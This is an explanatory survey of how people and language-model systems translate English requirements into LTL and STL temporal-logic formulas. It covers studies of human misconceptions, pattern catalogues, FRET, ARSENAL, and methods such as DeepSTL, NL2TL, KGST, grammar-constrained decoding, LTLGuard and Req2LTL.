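In that study, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) at Brown University investigated what people misunderstand about LTL. They first had 90 students write questions for one another, which helped reveal difficulties that experts might overlook. They then gave the most useful questions to two more groups of students and to 29 researchers who already knew some LTL. The questions concerned simple systems, such as a panel with a red, a green and a blue light. Participants translated English sentences into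 LTL, translated formulas into English, and judged whether a given trace satisfied a given formula.

In a later study, *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested more groups, including people at a research symposium on temporal logic. Some questions covered a version of LTL for finite traces. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers in both studies.

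| Group | English to formula | Formula to English |
|---|---|---|
| *First study* | | |
| 57 logic students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |
| *Later study* | | |
| 22 students of self-programming agents, 2023 | 21% | 16% |
| 18 students of the same course, 2024 | 25% | 16% |
| 24 symposium participants and colleagues | 34% | 20% |
| 31 embedded-systems students, before a lecture on LTL | 66% | 48% |
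| 24 students of the same course, after it | 63% | 39% |

The questions varied, so the rows are not directly comparable, but every group did worse at writing formulas than at reading them. The symposium participants included leading researchers, yet a third of their formulas were wrong. Some participants were in a hurry because they had 15 minutes to finish during the event.

The gap between the columns may overstate the difference in understanding. A written formula is either equivalent to the correct one or not, but a vague English answer can still be marked correct. Greenman and colleagues point out that someone can turn "Red U Green" into "Red is on until Green is on" without showing what they think "until" means. Translating a formula into English is also an easier test than the capture-the-flag game, where participants had to work out everything the formula allowed.

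### Which mistakes carry over to STL?

Neither study tested STL, but it shares most of LTL's operators, and several of the common mistakes can occur in the same form.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out a G. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) reports that this was also the most common mistake in the Brown group's online tutor. About 254 users had answered 2,261 questions, 23% of them wrongly, and 29% of the wrong answers involved a G that the user had left out or wrongly assumed. In STL, the formula p > 8 → F[0,2] open looks like a standing rule for the relief valve, but without a G around it, the formula applies only at time 0. If the pressure starts below 8 bar, the trace satisfies the formula whatever the valve does later.

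Another mistake is to expect F to pick out the *first* time something happens. When asked for a formula saying that the red light is on in exactly one state, several students and researchers wrote that red is eventually on and is off from the next state onwards. Their formula also allows the light to flash any number of times beforehand. An engineer might make the same mistake by writing F[0,60] G[0,30](pump on) for a pump that must start once and then run for 30 seconds. This formula also allows the pump to start and stall five times before running for 30 seconds.

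People also attach a condition to the wrong instant. In LTL, they wrote formulas that counted the second of two steps from the beginning instead of from the first step. Formula C for the relief valve similarly counts the ten seconds from the rise in pressure instead of from the valve's opening. STL creates more opportunities for this mistake because each nested operator can have its own time window.

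People make mistakes when reading "until" formulas as well as when writing them. About half of the 57 students, and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud, took a formula with U to be true even if its second condition never occurred. In STL, (safe mode) U[0,60] reset requires a reset within 60 units of time. An engineer who only meant that the system must not leave safe mode without a reset would get a false alarm from every run that stayed in safe mode with no reset in that time.

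Some of the students' other answers were reasonable readings of an unclear sentence. For "Blue will turn on", they wrote a formula that required the light to be off first, while the researchers meant only that it would be on at some point. STL users also have to distinguish an event, such as turning on, from a state, such as being on. Mistakes about LTL's "next state" operator do not carry over directly, because STL has no such operator. But STL has its own sources of error in thresholds, units and time limits, which questions about coloured lights cannot test.

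Engineering work also provides some evidence. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) presents STL formulas for dangerous traffic situations, based on an international standard for testing automated driving. The team had backgrounds in logic but still used a debugging tool to inspect what their draft formulas meant and revise them. This is one team's experience and gives no error rate, but it suggests that even specialists can't count on writing such formulas correctly the first time.

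### How much is a person's approval worth?

The accuracy figures from the games do not transfer directly to engineering reviews. Many participants were novices, and they had never seen the game before and had little to lose by being wrong. An engineer knows the system and can consult colleagues or run a simulation. The games also required participants to plan moves around a map, which a reviewer comparing a formula with a sentence does not have to do. The games were easier in that their rules for winning were exact, while an engineer's intentions often aren't. In both settings, though, the central task is to look for behaviour that the formula allows and the requirement forbids, or the reverse.

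Suppose a language model translates 80 out of 100 requirements correctly, and a reviewer judges both correct and incorrect formulas with 65% accuracy, as in the second game. The reviewer would approve 52 correct formulas and 7 wrong ones, so 88% of the approved formulas would be correct, up from 80% before review. But the reviewer would also reject 28 correct formulas while catching 13 wrong ones. If the reviewer instead approved nearly everything, the share of correct formulas would stay close to 80%, and most of the wrong ones would have a person's approval.

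Translation systems often require this kind of review. In *Automating Requirements Formalization*, Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues (2026) note that systems based on language models usually leave the user to validate whole formulas, which they argue can be as hard as writing them. In *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages*, Prasad, Austen and colleagues (2026) predict that people will approve complicated output without really checking it, as they do with security warnings.

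Both groups prefer to show people example traces and ask whether each one is acceptable. In experiments by Prasad and colleagues, novices using this method matched people with training when choosing among LTL formulas. *Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026), a set of slides on the same work, reports that participants with essentially no knowledge of LTL needed a median of 8 to 13 judgements, depending on the number of candidate formulas. For each judgement, they only had to compare one concrete run with what they wanted, without having to understand a formula. This differs from the task in the STL games.

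Showing a reviewer a formula and asking for approval is therefore weak protection against errors, even when the reviewer is an expert and feels sure. Having reviewers draw a few permitted runs is not enough either, since they can draw correct ones and still miss a run that the formula wrongly permits. They need to see the runs that would distinguish a wrong formula from the intended one. People who write reference formulas for datasets or grade a model's translations can make the same mistakes, which then affect the model's score.

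## How were requirements formalised before language models?

Temporal formulas are hard for people to write, so earlier methods let engineers pick a ready-made formula from a catalogue, write in a restricted English that a program converts into a formula, or write more freely and have a parser analyse the grammar. Most of these methods produce LTL or MTL formulas. He et al. believed their system was the first to translate unrestricted English into STL.

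### Specification patterns

A specification pattern is a formula with blanks to fill in. *Patterns in Property Specifications for Finite-State Verification* (Dwyer, Avrunin and Corbett, 1999) gives the example of a lift that may arrive at a floor at most twice between a call from that floor and the opening of its doors there. Expressing this requirement in LTL takes five nested "until" operators. An engineer with a catalogue of patterns can look up the formula instead of working it out.

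The engineer first chooses a pattern, which is a kind of behaviour. A pattern may require a condition to hold always, never, at some point or a limited number of times. It may also require one condition to follow another ("response") or come before it ("precedence"), and both of these extend to longer chains of conditions. The engineer then chooses a scope, the part of the run in which the pattern applies: all of it, before an event R, after an event Q, between Q and R, or after Q until R. The last two differ only if R never occurs, in which case "between" requires nothing but "after Q until R" still applies.

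Suppose the relief valve must not open before the pressure has exceeded 8 bar. This is precedence over the whole run, and its LTL template is F P → (¬P U (S ∧ ¬P)). Filling the blanks gives:

F open → (¬open U (p > 8 ∧ ¬open))

If the valve ever opens, it must first stay closed until the pressure exceeds 8 bar. This restricts only the first opening. Once the pressure has exceeded 8 bar, the valve may open at any later time, even at 2 bar. The catalogue entry includes a warning that precedence does not pair each P (here, an opening) with its own S (pressure above 8 bar), but this helps only if the engineer reads and understands it. Patterns give engineers formulas that experts have worked out in advance, but an engineer can still choose the wrong pattern.

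To see how much the patterns cover, Dwyer and colleagues collected 555 specifications from at least 35 sources. Most of the specifications were already in a formal language. The team matched 511 (92%) to a pattern, and response, "always" and "never" alone accounted for 80%. The team and its collaborators and students had written 304 of the specifications. They wrote 139 of those after the catalogue existed, and all 139 matched a pattern. Without them, the share that matched is still 89%. A more serious limit is that people had already formalised most of the sample, so it gives little evidence about requirements that people fail to formalise. The team also did not test whether patterns help people write formulas faster or more correctly.

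The original patterns had no clock times. Real-time extensions attach time intervals to the operators, as MTL does. Mendoza and colleagues describe one extension, PSP, that also pairs each pattern with a sentence in structured English. Earlier researchers had used PSP to formalise 22 requirements for an industrial indoor positioning system. *Events in Property Patterns* extends the LTL templates to events.

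Published STL formulas also fall into a few groups. He and colleagues sorted 130 of them into four templates:

| Template | Form | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Invariance or reachability | G φ or F φ | 30.0% |
| Immediate response | G(φ → ψ), with no temporal operators inside | 20.8% |
| Temporal response | G(φ → ψ), with temporal operators inside but not nested | 25.4% |
| Stabilisation or recurrence | one operator directly inside another, such as F G φ | 23.8% |

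The fit is loose in places. Nineteen of the formulas in the last two groups were ad hoc constructions.

### Restricted English

With restricted English, the engineer writes a sentence in a fixed form and need not see a formula. The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax (EARS) is a light version with a few sentence templates built on keywords: "while" for a state in which the requirement applies, "when" for an event that triggers it, and "if … then" for an unwanted situation. The keyword distinguishes a state from an event, but the rest of the sentence is ordinary English, so EARS is easy to adopt but does not produce a formula by itself.

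NASA's Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool (FRET) does. Giannakopoulou, Pressburger and colleagues, in *Formal Requirements Elicitation with FRET* (2020), built its language, FRETish, on ideas from temporal logic, the pattern catalogue and EARS. Conrad, Titolo and colleagues (2022), in *A Compositional Proof Framework for FRETish Requirements*, work through a requirement for an aircraft in flight. It must raise a warning within 3 seconds of coming within 250 feet horizontally and 50 feet vertically of an intruder. In FRET's fields, this becomes:

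| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Scope | in flight mode |
| Condition | when horizontal_distance ≤ 250 & vertical_distance ≤ 50 |
| Component | the aircraft |
| Shall | shall |
| Timing | within 3 seconds |
| Response | satisfy warning_alert |

FRET finds the template for this combination of scope, condition and timing and fills in the entries. The core of the resulting formula is:

Y³(trigger ∧ ¬alert) → once[0,2](start ∨ alert)

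Y³ means "three time steps ago", with one step per second. The trigger is the instant the distance condition becomes true, or the start of the flight if the condition already holds then. If a trigger occurred three steps ago with no alert at that step, an alert must have come in one of the three steps since, unless a new flight has started. The rest of the formula applies this test throughout every flight.

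The formula looks backwards, which suits live monitoring. A forward-looking STL version would be roughly as follows, with "near" standing for the two distance limits:

G(rise(flight ∧ near) → F[0,3](alert ∨ ¬flight))

The formula includes "¬flight" because in FRETish the end of a mode cancels any deadline still running. The satellite requirement discussed earlier did not specify whether this should happen. FRETish applies the rule to every requirement with this scope and timing, whether or not the engineer has thought about it.

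Conrad and colleagues used a theorem prover to show that the generated formula is true on exactly the traces that the FRETish sentence allows. Their proof covers all 160 combinations of scope, condition and timing that FRET then offered. This guarantee is much stronger than a pattern catalogue's, but an engineer can still write a FRETish sentence that doesn't express the intended requirement.

Mavridou, Bourbouh and colleagues (2020), in *The Ten Lockheed Martin Cyber-Physical Challenges*, went through four versions of one autopilot requirement. If the aircraft is rolled more than 30 degrees when "roll hold" mode engages, the autopilot must set its reference angle to 30 degrees in the same direction. The first version applied only when the whole condition changed from false to true. The team noticed this in FRET's simulator, where users edit a trace and watch the verdict change. The second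 version hid the moment of engagement inside a variable. The third used the scope field and produced this formula:

H((roll_hold ∧ (FTP ∨ Y ¬roll_hold)) → (|roll| > 30 → reference = 30 · sign(roll)))

H means "historically", Y means "at the previous step" and FTP marks the first step of the run, so the rule applies whenever the mode has just begun. A verification tool then found that the autopilot model broke the rule because at a roll of −90 degrees, the reference was 0 instead of −30. The fourth version specifies the *previous* roll angle, and the model satisfies it. But Mavridou and colleagues think the error was in the model, which would mean the fourth version only describes that error.

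FRETish captured 69 of the 74 requirements (93%) in the ten Lockheed Martin problems, using only 7 of the 112 templates then available. About three quarters of the formalisations used the simplest template, "the component shall always satisfy …". Some of the 69 needed workarounds, such as helper variables for a signal's previous value and nine separate requirements for one matrix. Of the five requirements left out, two were unclear even to the domain expert, one was trivial, one was outside the scope of the model, and one needed a condition that persists for 10 seconds. FRETish could not yet express such a condition, but *Monitoring ROS2* (2022) uses a later version that can.

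*Adventures in FRET and Specification* (Farrell, Luckcuck et al., 2025) reports four more case studies, including one with 121 requirements for a lung ventilator. For an aircraft engine controller, 14 original requirements became 42 after discussions with the industrial partner and a study of 20 test cases. Much of the effort of using FRET goes into this kind of work, which any careful formalisation would need. FRET also lacks the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists", so seven requirements for an inspection rover needed helper variables.

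The single timing field is a more awkward limit for STL. In the version that Conrad and colleagues formalised, the response has no timing of its own, so an engineer cannot write one requirement that the relief valve open within 2 seconds and stay open for 10 seconds. The engineer could add a second requirement that the valve stay open for 10 seconds whenever it opens, but that would also apply to openings unrelated to pressure.

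Newer versions of FRET are more expressive. *Automated Formalization of Probabilistic Requirements from Structured Natural Language* (2025) adds probabilities and 80 templates for "holding" conditions. Mendoza and colleagues explain that "upon" now marks the instant a condition becomes true, as in valve formula B, while "whenever" covers every instant at which it is true, as in formula A. FRET's output is still not STL because it counts time in discrete steps, but its conditions can contain numerical thresholds. For one test set, two experts converted 14 published STL requirements to FRETish by dividing time into steps and treating each numerical predicate as a proposition.

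Engineers also have to learn FRETish. Giannakopoulou and colleagues found that developers needed help at first but soon became effective because their requirements followed recurring patterns. *A Methodology for Developing a Verifiable Aircraft Engine Controller from Formal Requirements* (2021) likewise reports no steep learning curve. Both accounts come from FRET's developers or experienced users, and neither measured how often newcomers chose the wrong field.

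### Parsing freer English

ARSENAL, a system that Ghosh, Elenius and colleagues (2014), in *ARSENAL*, built mainly at the research institute SRI International, accepts sentences that follow no template. One of its examples comes from an incubator for infants. The sentence begins "If the Status attribute of the Lower Desired Temperature is invalid" and goes on to require that the system set a failure flag to true. ARSENAL processes it in four steps:

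1. A preprocessor uses a glossary to join phrases into single terms, such as Lower_Desired_Temperature.
2. A general-purpose parser finds the grammatical links between words, for example that "of" connects the status attribute to the temperature.
3. Hand-written "type rules" turn these links into logical relations and store them in a table. The "if" clause becomes the condition of an implication, and "set … to" becomes an equality.
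4. A second set of rules reads the table and writes the formula.

The result is:

G(Lower_Desired_Temperature.Status_attribute = Invalid → Regulator_Interface_Failure = TRUE)

ARSENAL adds the G ("always") operator unless the sentence contains a word such as "initialize". This protects against omitting G, a common error in the LTL studies.

The engineer can write almost normally, but someone has to supply the glossary and adapt the rules to each field. Ghosh and colleagues tuned the system on 112 sentences and tested it on 188 others, where it scored 0.63 on a scale from 0 to 1. The score measures how much the parts of the generated formulas overlap with those of the correct ones, not the percentage of sentences translated correctly. A formula missing only a "not" can therefore score well and still be badly wrong.

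ARSENAL's rules treated "never" as an expression of time, so they dropped the negation from a requirement that a railway radio unit "shall never initiate a communication session". ARSENAL also failed to recognise "anything but" as a negation, and it lost most of another sentence because the parser found no link between "write" and "access". Even in a field ARSENAL had been tuned for, only 65% of the formulas were correct when the researchers changed "if A then B" to "B if A" in 40 incubator sentences.

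ARSENAL applies the same rules every time, so an expert can trace an error to a particular rule and correct it. It also checks whether the formulas can all be true together, which catches contradictions. However, it does not prove that a formula matches its sentence, and a misreading that contradicts no other formula will pass the check.

Its LTL output has no clock times. Barrientos and colleagues describe later rule-based systems that produce MTL, but these had difficulty with expressions such as "every hour" and "immediately after" and with the order of clauses. Fang and colleagues argue that rule-based methods require considerable expertise and work only on text that fits their patterns.

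### Learning formulas from recorded traces

Another approach infers an STL formula from recorded runs instead of from a sentence. Some methods search for the formula's structure as well as its numbers, but in the simplest form an engineer supplies a template with an unknown number, such as G(rise(p > 8) → F[0,τ] open), and a program finds the smallest τ for which every recorded trace satisfies the formula. Suppose the relief valve took 0.8, 1.1 and 3.4 seconds to open in three recorded runs. The program would return τ = 3.4, although the requirement allows only 2 seconds. The resulting formula describes what the valve does, including its fault, much as the fourth autopilot requirement described the model. People can show which behaviour is intended by labelling traces as acceptable or unacceptable. Mendoza and colleagues describe earlier tools in which a user who disagrees with a formula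 provides a counterexample, and the program looks for a new formula that agrees with all the examples so far.

### A fixed step from text to formula

Patterns and FRETish are still useful because they split the translation into two steps. A person first decides what the sentence means and records the decision in a few fields. Fixed rules then generate the formula, and for FRETish a proof shows that these rules are correct. An engineer can check "upon" or "within 3 seconds" without reading the nested operators that these phrases produce. The first step requires an understanding of ordinary English, which rules like ARSENAL's handled poorly. A language model can take over this step, as in the system by Mendoza and colleagues, where the model generates FRETish or PSP and fixed rules convert it into a formula.

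## How are language models made to write STL formulas?

A language model writes text one token (a word, part of a word or a symbol) at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, given the input and what it has written so far, and a program picks one token. To translate a requirement into STL this way, the model must have learned what STL formulas look like, either from training or from its instructions.

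One sentence, adapted from an example by He and colleagues, will show how the methods differ:

"Whenever Op_Cmd changes to Passive, Spd_Act must change to 0 within 500 time units."

The names suggest an operating command and an actual speed. The published formula for this requirement is:

G(rise(Op_Cmd = Passive) → F[0,500](Spd_Act = 0))

### DeepSTL: training from scratch

DeepSTL, presented at a software engineering conference in 2022, was trained only on pairs of English sentences and STL formulas. Few such pairs were public, so He and colleagues used a program to draw random formulas from a restricted part of STL and write English sentences for each from templates, which gave 120,000 pairs. The restrictions kept the English manageable. For example, a formula could join at most two predicates with "and" or "or", and the only nested operators were F G and G F around a single predicate.

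The model is a small transformer, a type of neural network that can relate each word in a sentence to every other word. Engineers can call a signal anything, so no fixed vocabulary covers every name. He and colleagues therefore split names and numbers into single characters, so that PWM becomes P, W, M and 12.5 becomes 1, 2, a decimal point and 5. The model then copies them character by character. This copying is difficult, and an older type of network that they trained for comparison turned "RWs_angular_momentum" into "RWs_angular_mxyomemeEqm".

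During training, the model predicts each token of a formula from the correct tokens before it. In use, it has only its own earlier output to go on, so one mistake can lead to others. For the original wording of the example sentence, DeepSTL wrote:

G(rise(Op_Cmd = Passive) → F[0,500] rise(Spd_Act = 0))

The second "rise" alters the requirement, although it is a defensible reading of "changes to 0". If the speed is already 0 when the command arrives and stays there, it never *becomes* 0, so this formula fails while the published one holds. DeepSTL's confidence was higher for this output than for the paper's other two examples. He and colleagues note that the model sometimes has high confidence in a wrong answer.

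DeepSTL's formula accuracy, measured here as the share of tokens that match the reference formula position by position, was 0.987 on generated sentences held out from training. It fell to 0.712 on 14 requirements from the literature, although He and colleagues had picked clear requirements that fitted the model's templates. The generated sentences used only 265 different English words, apart from signal names, so a model trained only on them has learned little that would help when an engineer phrases something differently.

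### NL2TL: hiding the conditions

In *NL2TL*, Chen, Gandhi and colleagues (2023) started instead from T5, a Google model already trained on a large amount of English text. They also simplified its task. "Whenever the command changes, the speed must drop within 500 time units" and "whenever the doorbell rings, the dog must bark within 500 time units" have the same logical structure, which a model can learn without any information about motors or dogs.

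Their method replaces each concrete condition with a placeholder, which they call lifting. For the example sentence, it would work like this:

1. GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, finds the conditions and hides them: "Whenever prop_1, prop_2 within 500 time units."
2. A T5 model fine-tuned on about 28,000 lifted pairs translates what is left: globally (prop_1 imply finally[0,500] prop_2).
3. A program replaces the placeholders with the conditions, written in the format the system needs.

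The time interval stays in the skeleton, so T5 must generate it correctly. A placeholder replaces a threshold such as "above 50 km/h", along with its signal name and unit. The skeleton can therefore be correct even when the grounding is wrong.

Lifting also postpones the choice between a state and an event. The grammar Chen and colleagues use has no "rise" operator, and "whenever the command *is* Passive" and "whenever the command *changes to* Passive" produce the same skeleton. The person or program that fills in prop_1 has to preserve the difference.

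The notation of the formulas strongly affected accuracy. Chen and colleagues tested T5 on lifted sentences and counted a formula as correct only if it was entirely right. The larger of their two T5 models scored 97.5% when it wrote operators as words and placed "imply" between its two conditions, as in the skeleton above. It scored 88.2% with symbols in place of words, and 73.1% with words but with each operator placed before its conditions. All three notations express the same logic, but the first is closest to the English that T5 was trained on.

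The first step can also introduce errors. In "pick up the apple and then bring it to me", "the apple" and "it" refer to the same object, but the method has no special way to recognise this. A model that rewrites the sentence with placeholders may also change other words. *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs* (English, Simon and colleagues, 2025) shows GPT-4o dropping the word "eventually" while lifting a sentence, which removes a temporal operator before translation begins.

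They solve this with BERT, a model that labels words instead of writing new text. It labels each token 0 if it belongs to no condition, 1 if it belongs to the first, and so on. "Asset" and a later "it" can both get the label 2, and words labelled 0 stay unchanged. STL translation still uses placeholders. *SCP-NL2TL* (2026), for instance, works with formulas made of numbered placeholders and time intervals.

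### Prompting a general model

The simplest method is to give a general-purpose model the requirement and a set of instructions, called a prompt, without training the model further. The prompt that Fang and colleagues used for GPT-4 and other models explains each of the operators U, F and G in one sentence, gives the form of a predicate, and lists the permitted symbols.

That list affects what the formula can mean. It has no "rise", so a model that follows the instructions must build the change from other operators or, more simply, write a state condition:

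G(Op_Cmd = Passive → F[0,500](Spd_Act = 0))

As in formula A for the relief valve, the time limit now restarts at every instant when the condition holds, so the speed must not rise again and stay high while the command is still Passive. The person who wrote the prompt may not have considered this difference.

A prompt can also include worked examples, each pairing a sentence with its formula. Chen and colleagues found that GPT-3's accuracy rose with the number of examples up to about 20, then levelled off. They tested this only on formulas with two or three conditions.

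Fang and colleagues show what can go wrong with instructions alone. Their requirement is that whenever a signal z₂ leaves the range −0.5 to 0.5 in the first 500 time units, another signal z₁ must exceed 1 within the next 200 and stay above 1 for at least 50. GPT-4's answer, with the condition on z₂ shortened, was:

F[0,500](|z₂| > 0.5) → (F[0,200](z₁ > 1) ∧ G[0,50](z₁ > 1))

In this formula, the time limits for z₁ start at time 0 instead of when z₂ leaves its range. If z₂ leaves its range at time 400, the formula requires z₁ to have been above 1 from time 0 to time 50. The two parts about z₁ are also side by side, as in formula C for the relief valve, so the formula loses the allowance of 200 time units.

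This was a version of GPT-4 from early 2024, and newer models do much better. In *Feedback Makes Perfect* (Ye and Yin, 2026), the strongest models tested translated about 89% of requirements correctly on the first attempt.

### KGST: a draft, five examples and a revision

Fang and colleagues' own method, Knowledge-Guided STL Transformation (KGST), combines training with prompting. It has three steps:

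1. LLaMA 3-8B, a fairly small open model fine-tuned on pairs of sentences and formulas, writes a draft.
2. A search program finds the five sentences in the training data that are most similar to the new one and retrieves them with their formulas.
3. GPT-4 receives the sentence, the draft and the five pairs, with instructions to check the draft and correct it.

For the example sentence, the search might return a requirement that a valve close within 20 time units of a mode change. The signals and numbers differ, but the formula shows how to place the deadline and the dataset's notation for "changes to".

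In the case of z₁ and z₂, the fine-tuned model's draft was:

F[0,500](|z₂| > 0.5 → F[0,200] G[0,50](z₁ > 1))

The part about z₁ is now right, but the F at the front makes the formula almost worthless. The whole formula is true if the condition is false at even one instant, as in the survey answer about the vehicle's speed. The final KGST formula is correct because it has a G in place of that F. Fang and colleagues describe the trigger in both faulty formulas as a syntax error, but both formulas are well formed and the error is in their meaning.

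They removed the steps one at a time to find out which ones matter. The scores below are for 2,000 test sentences, and formula accuracy is again the share of matching tokens.

| Method | Formula accuracy |
|---|---|
| KGST in full | 0.5587 |
| Without fine-tuning: GPT-4 writes the formula from the five retrieved pairs | 0.5360 |
| Without revision: the fine-tuned model's draft is final | 0.4956 |
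| GPT-4 alone, with the list of rules | 0.4733 |
| GPT-4 revising its own draft, without retrieved pairs | 0.4422 |

The retrieved pairs seem to account for most of the improvement. GPT-4 scored 0.063 higher with them than alone, and the fine-tuned draft added only another 0.023. Part of the gain may come from notation, because the pairs came from the same dataset as the test sentences, and a model can raise a token-matching score by copying the dataset's style. But the pairs probably helped with meaning as well, since five students who judged 100 of the formulas by hand also found more correct ones from KGST (62.4%) than from GPT-4 alone (53.0%).

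In the last row, GPT-4 wrote a formula, commented on it and revised it. The result was slightly worse than its first attempt, including in the students' judgements (51.2% against 53.0%). The differences are small, and Fang and colleagues give no margin of error, so the safest conclusion is that self-revision did not help. They argue that revision needs outside knowledge. Repeating KGST's revision step also made no real difference, which they attribute to GPT-4 seeing the same five pairs each time.

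### Allowing only grammatical output

None of these methods stops a model from leaving out a bracket or writing "imply" twice in a row. A program can prevent such errors by intervening before the model generates its next token. English and colleagues call their version Grammar-Forced Translation (GraFT).

The program keeps track of the formula written so far and works out which tokens the grammar allows next. The model assigns each token v a score z_v, and the probabilities normally come from comparing the scores of all the tokens in its vocabulary. The program sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which leaves only the set V of allowed ones:

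p(v) = exp(z_v) / (sum of exp(z_u) over all u in V)

T5 has a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens. In GraFT, V contains between 1 and 20.

Suppose the model is translating the lifted example and has written "globally ( prop_1 imply". The probabilities here are invented:

| Next token | Before the restriction | After it |
|---|---|---|
| imply | 0.40 | 0 |
| prop_2 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| finally[0,500] | 0.24 | 0.40 |
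| globally[0,500] | 0.06 | 0.10 |

The restriction removes the ungrammatical second "imply". The most probable remaining token is prop_2, which gives "globally (prop_1 imply prop_2)". This formula is valid but has no deadline, so the speed would have to be 0 at the instant the command changes. The right token, "finally", is still less probable than prop_2, because removing forbidden tokens doesn't change the relative probabilities of the allowed ones. The restriction therefore cannot correct a model that ranks a wrong token above the right one when the grammar allows both.

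English and colleagues also apply the restriction during training, which can affect which operator the model prefers. Training reduces a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token. If "finally" is correct in the table, removing the forbidden token lowers the penalty from 1.43 to 0.92 without the model learning anything. Training then no longer has to teach the model to avoid "imply" here and can focus on the choice between "finally" and prop_2. In their experiments, this improved accuracy most when there was little training data.

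Some programs repair a faulty formula after the model writes it. *NeuroNL2LTL* (2026), a system for LTL, first tries simple fixes such as adding a missing bracket, then uses a trained network, and rejects the translation if both fail. A repair can introduce a new error. In the antenna requirement discussed earlier, the position of one bracket determined whether "always" covered the second half of the formula, and a program given only the formula cannot determine where that bracket belongs.

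### LTLGuard: small models with symbolic checks

Some companies do not want to send confidential requirements to an outside AI provider. Andresel, Mateis and colleagues (2026), in *LTLGUARD*, therefore worked with open models of 4 to 14 billion parameters, small enough for a company to run on its own computers. Such models know little about temporal logic, and LTLGuard makes up for this with several aids:

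- The program retrieves similar sentences and their LTL formulas, with placeholders for the conditions, and adds them to the prompt.
- A tool called SynCode restricts the output to the grammar, much as in GraFT but without any training.
- A parser reads the finished formula and returns any error message to the model for another attempt.
- A solver checks whether all the formulas can be true together. If they can't, it identifies a smaller group that already conflicts.

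Andresel and colleagues tested four models with and without these aids on 70 requirements. They counted a formula as correct if it was logically equivalent to the reference formula, even if written differently. The table shows results for two of the models.

| Setup | Qwen2.5-14B: valid | Qwen2.5-14B: correct | Mistral-Nemo-12B: valid | Mistral-Nemo-12B: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with basic prompt | 95.7% | 68.5% | 51.4% | 31.4% |
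| Grammar written in the prompt | 57.1% | 34.2% | 17.1% | 5.7% |
| The same, with SynCode | 97.1% | 50.0% | 85.7% | 27.1% |
| The same, with SynCode and retrieved examples | 95.7% | 75.7% | 92.8% | 67.1% |

Between the first and third rows, both models wrote more valid formulas but fewer correct ones. The drop in correct formulas probably came from putting the grammar in the prompt rather than from SynCode, because it already appears in the second row, where the prompt was the only change. But SynCode fixed the syntax far more completely than the meaning. With it, Mistral-Nemo wrote valid formulas for 86% of the requirements and correct ones for only 27%. Adding retrieved examples then more than doubled the share of correct formulas and hardly changed the share of valid ones.

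A model can also copy the interpretation used in its examples. "Whenever a and b do not hold" could mean that neither holds or that they do not both hold. When the retrieved pair used the second reading, so did the model's formula. When Andresel and colleagues removed that pair, the model chose the first reading, and when they changed the formula stored in the pair, the output changed with it. A company could use this to enforce its own conventions, but the model would also copy mistakes in the stored examples.

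The solver catches contradictions, which is useful, but it can miss mistranslations that don't cause one. In one test, three requirements conflicted: every request must be granted, no request shall be granted, and some request will be made. The model mistranslated the second as "there are never any requests". The solver still reported a conflict, but only between the second and third formulas. An engineer who looked into it might have found the mistranslation, but without the third requirement the solver would have reported no conflict.

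### Why valid syntax does not guarantee the right meaning

A grammar describes which formulas are well formed. It does not refer to the sentence that a formula is supposed to translate, so a guarantee based on the grammar alone holds equally for right and wrong translations. All of the following would pass a syntax check as translations of the example sentence:

- G(rise(Op_Cmd = Passive) → G[0,500](Spd_Act = 0)) requires the speed to be 0 immediately and to stay there for 500 time units.
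- G(rise(Op_Cmd = Passive) → F[0,5000](Spd_Act = 0)) allows ten times as long.
- G(rise(Op_Cmd = Passive) → ¬F[0,500](Spd_Act = 0)) forbids the speed from reaching 0 in that time, the opposite of the requirement. The older network that He and colleagues compared with DeepSTL produced this one.

Ye and Yin give an example in which a small current model had to translate the requirement that a projector's blackout blind must remain closed for the next five minutes. The model wrote F[0,300](blind closed), which is satisfied if the blind is closed for a single instant. The correct formula has G in place of F. The grammar allows both operators in that position, so restricting the model to grammatical formulas could not have prevented the mistake.

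A syntax guarantee is still useful because a monitoring program can run every formula and people don't have to spend time on missing brackets. But when a model mistranslates a sentence, people can no longer spot the error from invalid syntax.

### Req2LTL: building a tree first

Ma, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *Bridging Natural Language and Formal Specification* that GPT-4o identified nearly all the individual conditions in a set of aerospace requirements but often combined them wrongly. They designed their system, Req2LTL, to produce formulas that better match the meaning of the requirements. The model breaks each sentence into parts and records them in a tree, and fixed rules, rather than the model, turn the tree into LTL.

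LTL has no time limits, so the example sentence has to become "Whenever Op_Cmd changes to Passive, Spd_Act must eventually change to 0." The prompt leads the model through six steps:

1. Find what governs the whole sentence, such as "always" or an operating mode. Here it is "whenever".
2. Put this at the top of the tree, as "Globally".
3. Look for a temporal word that governs the current part, such as "eventually", and give it a node of its own.
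4. Look for a connection between two parts and split them. Here, the change of command implies the change of speed.
5. Check whether each remaining part is a single condition. If not, repeat steps 3 to 5 on it.
6. Record each condition in separate fields for the component, variable, relation and value.

The result would be:

- Globally
  - Implies
    - Op_Cmd = Passive
    - Eventually
      - Spd_Act = 0

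A program checks the tree, for example that "Implies" has exactly two branches and that conditions appear only at the leaves. It then builds the formula from the leaves up, producing G(Op_Cmd = Passive → F(Spd_Act = 0)). The formula represents the event as a state because the tree has no node for "rise".

As with FRETish, an engineer can check a structured record instead of a formula. Here the record is a tree, which the engineer can view and correct as a diagram. But if the model attaches "Eventually" to the wrong branch, the rules will produce the wrong formula.

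The small steps seem to matter more than the tree itself. On the aerospace requirements, experts accepted 88.4% of the full system's formulas, compared with 65.2% when the model wrote LTL directly, without a tree, and 58.9% when it had to build the whole tree in response to a single prompt.

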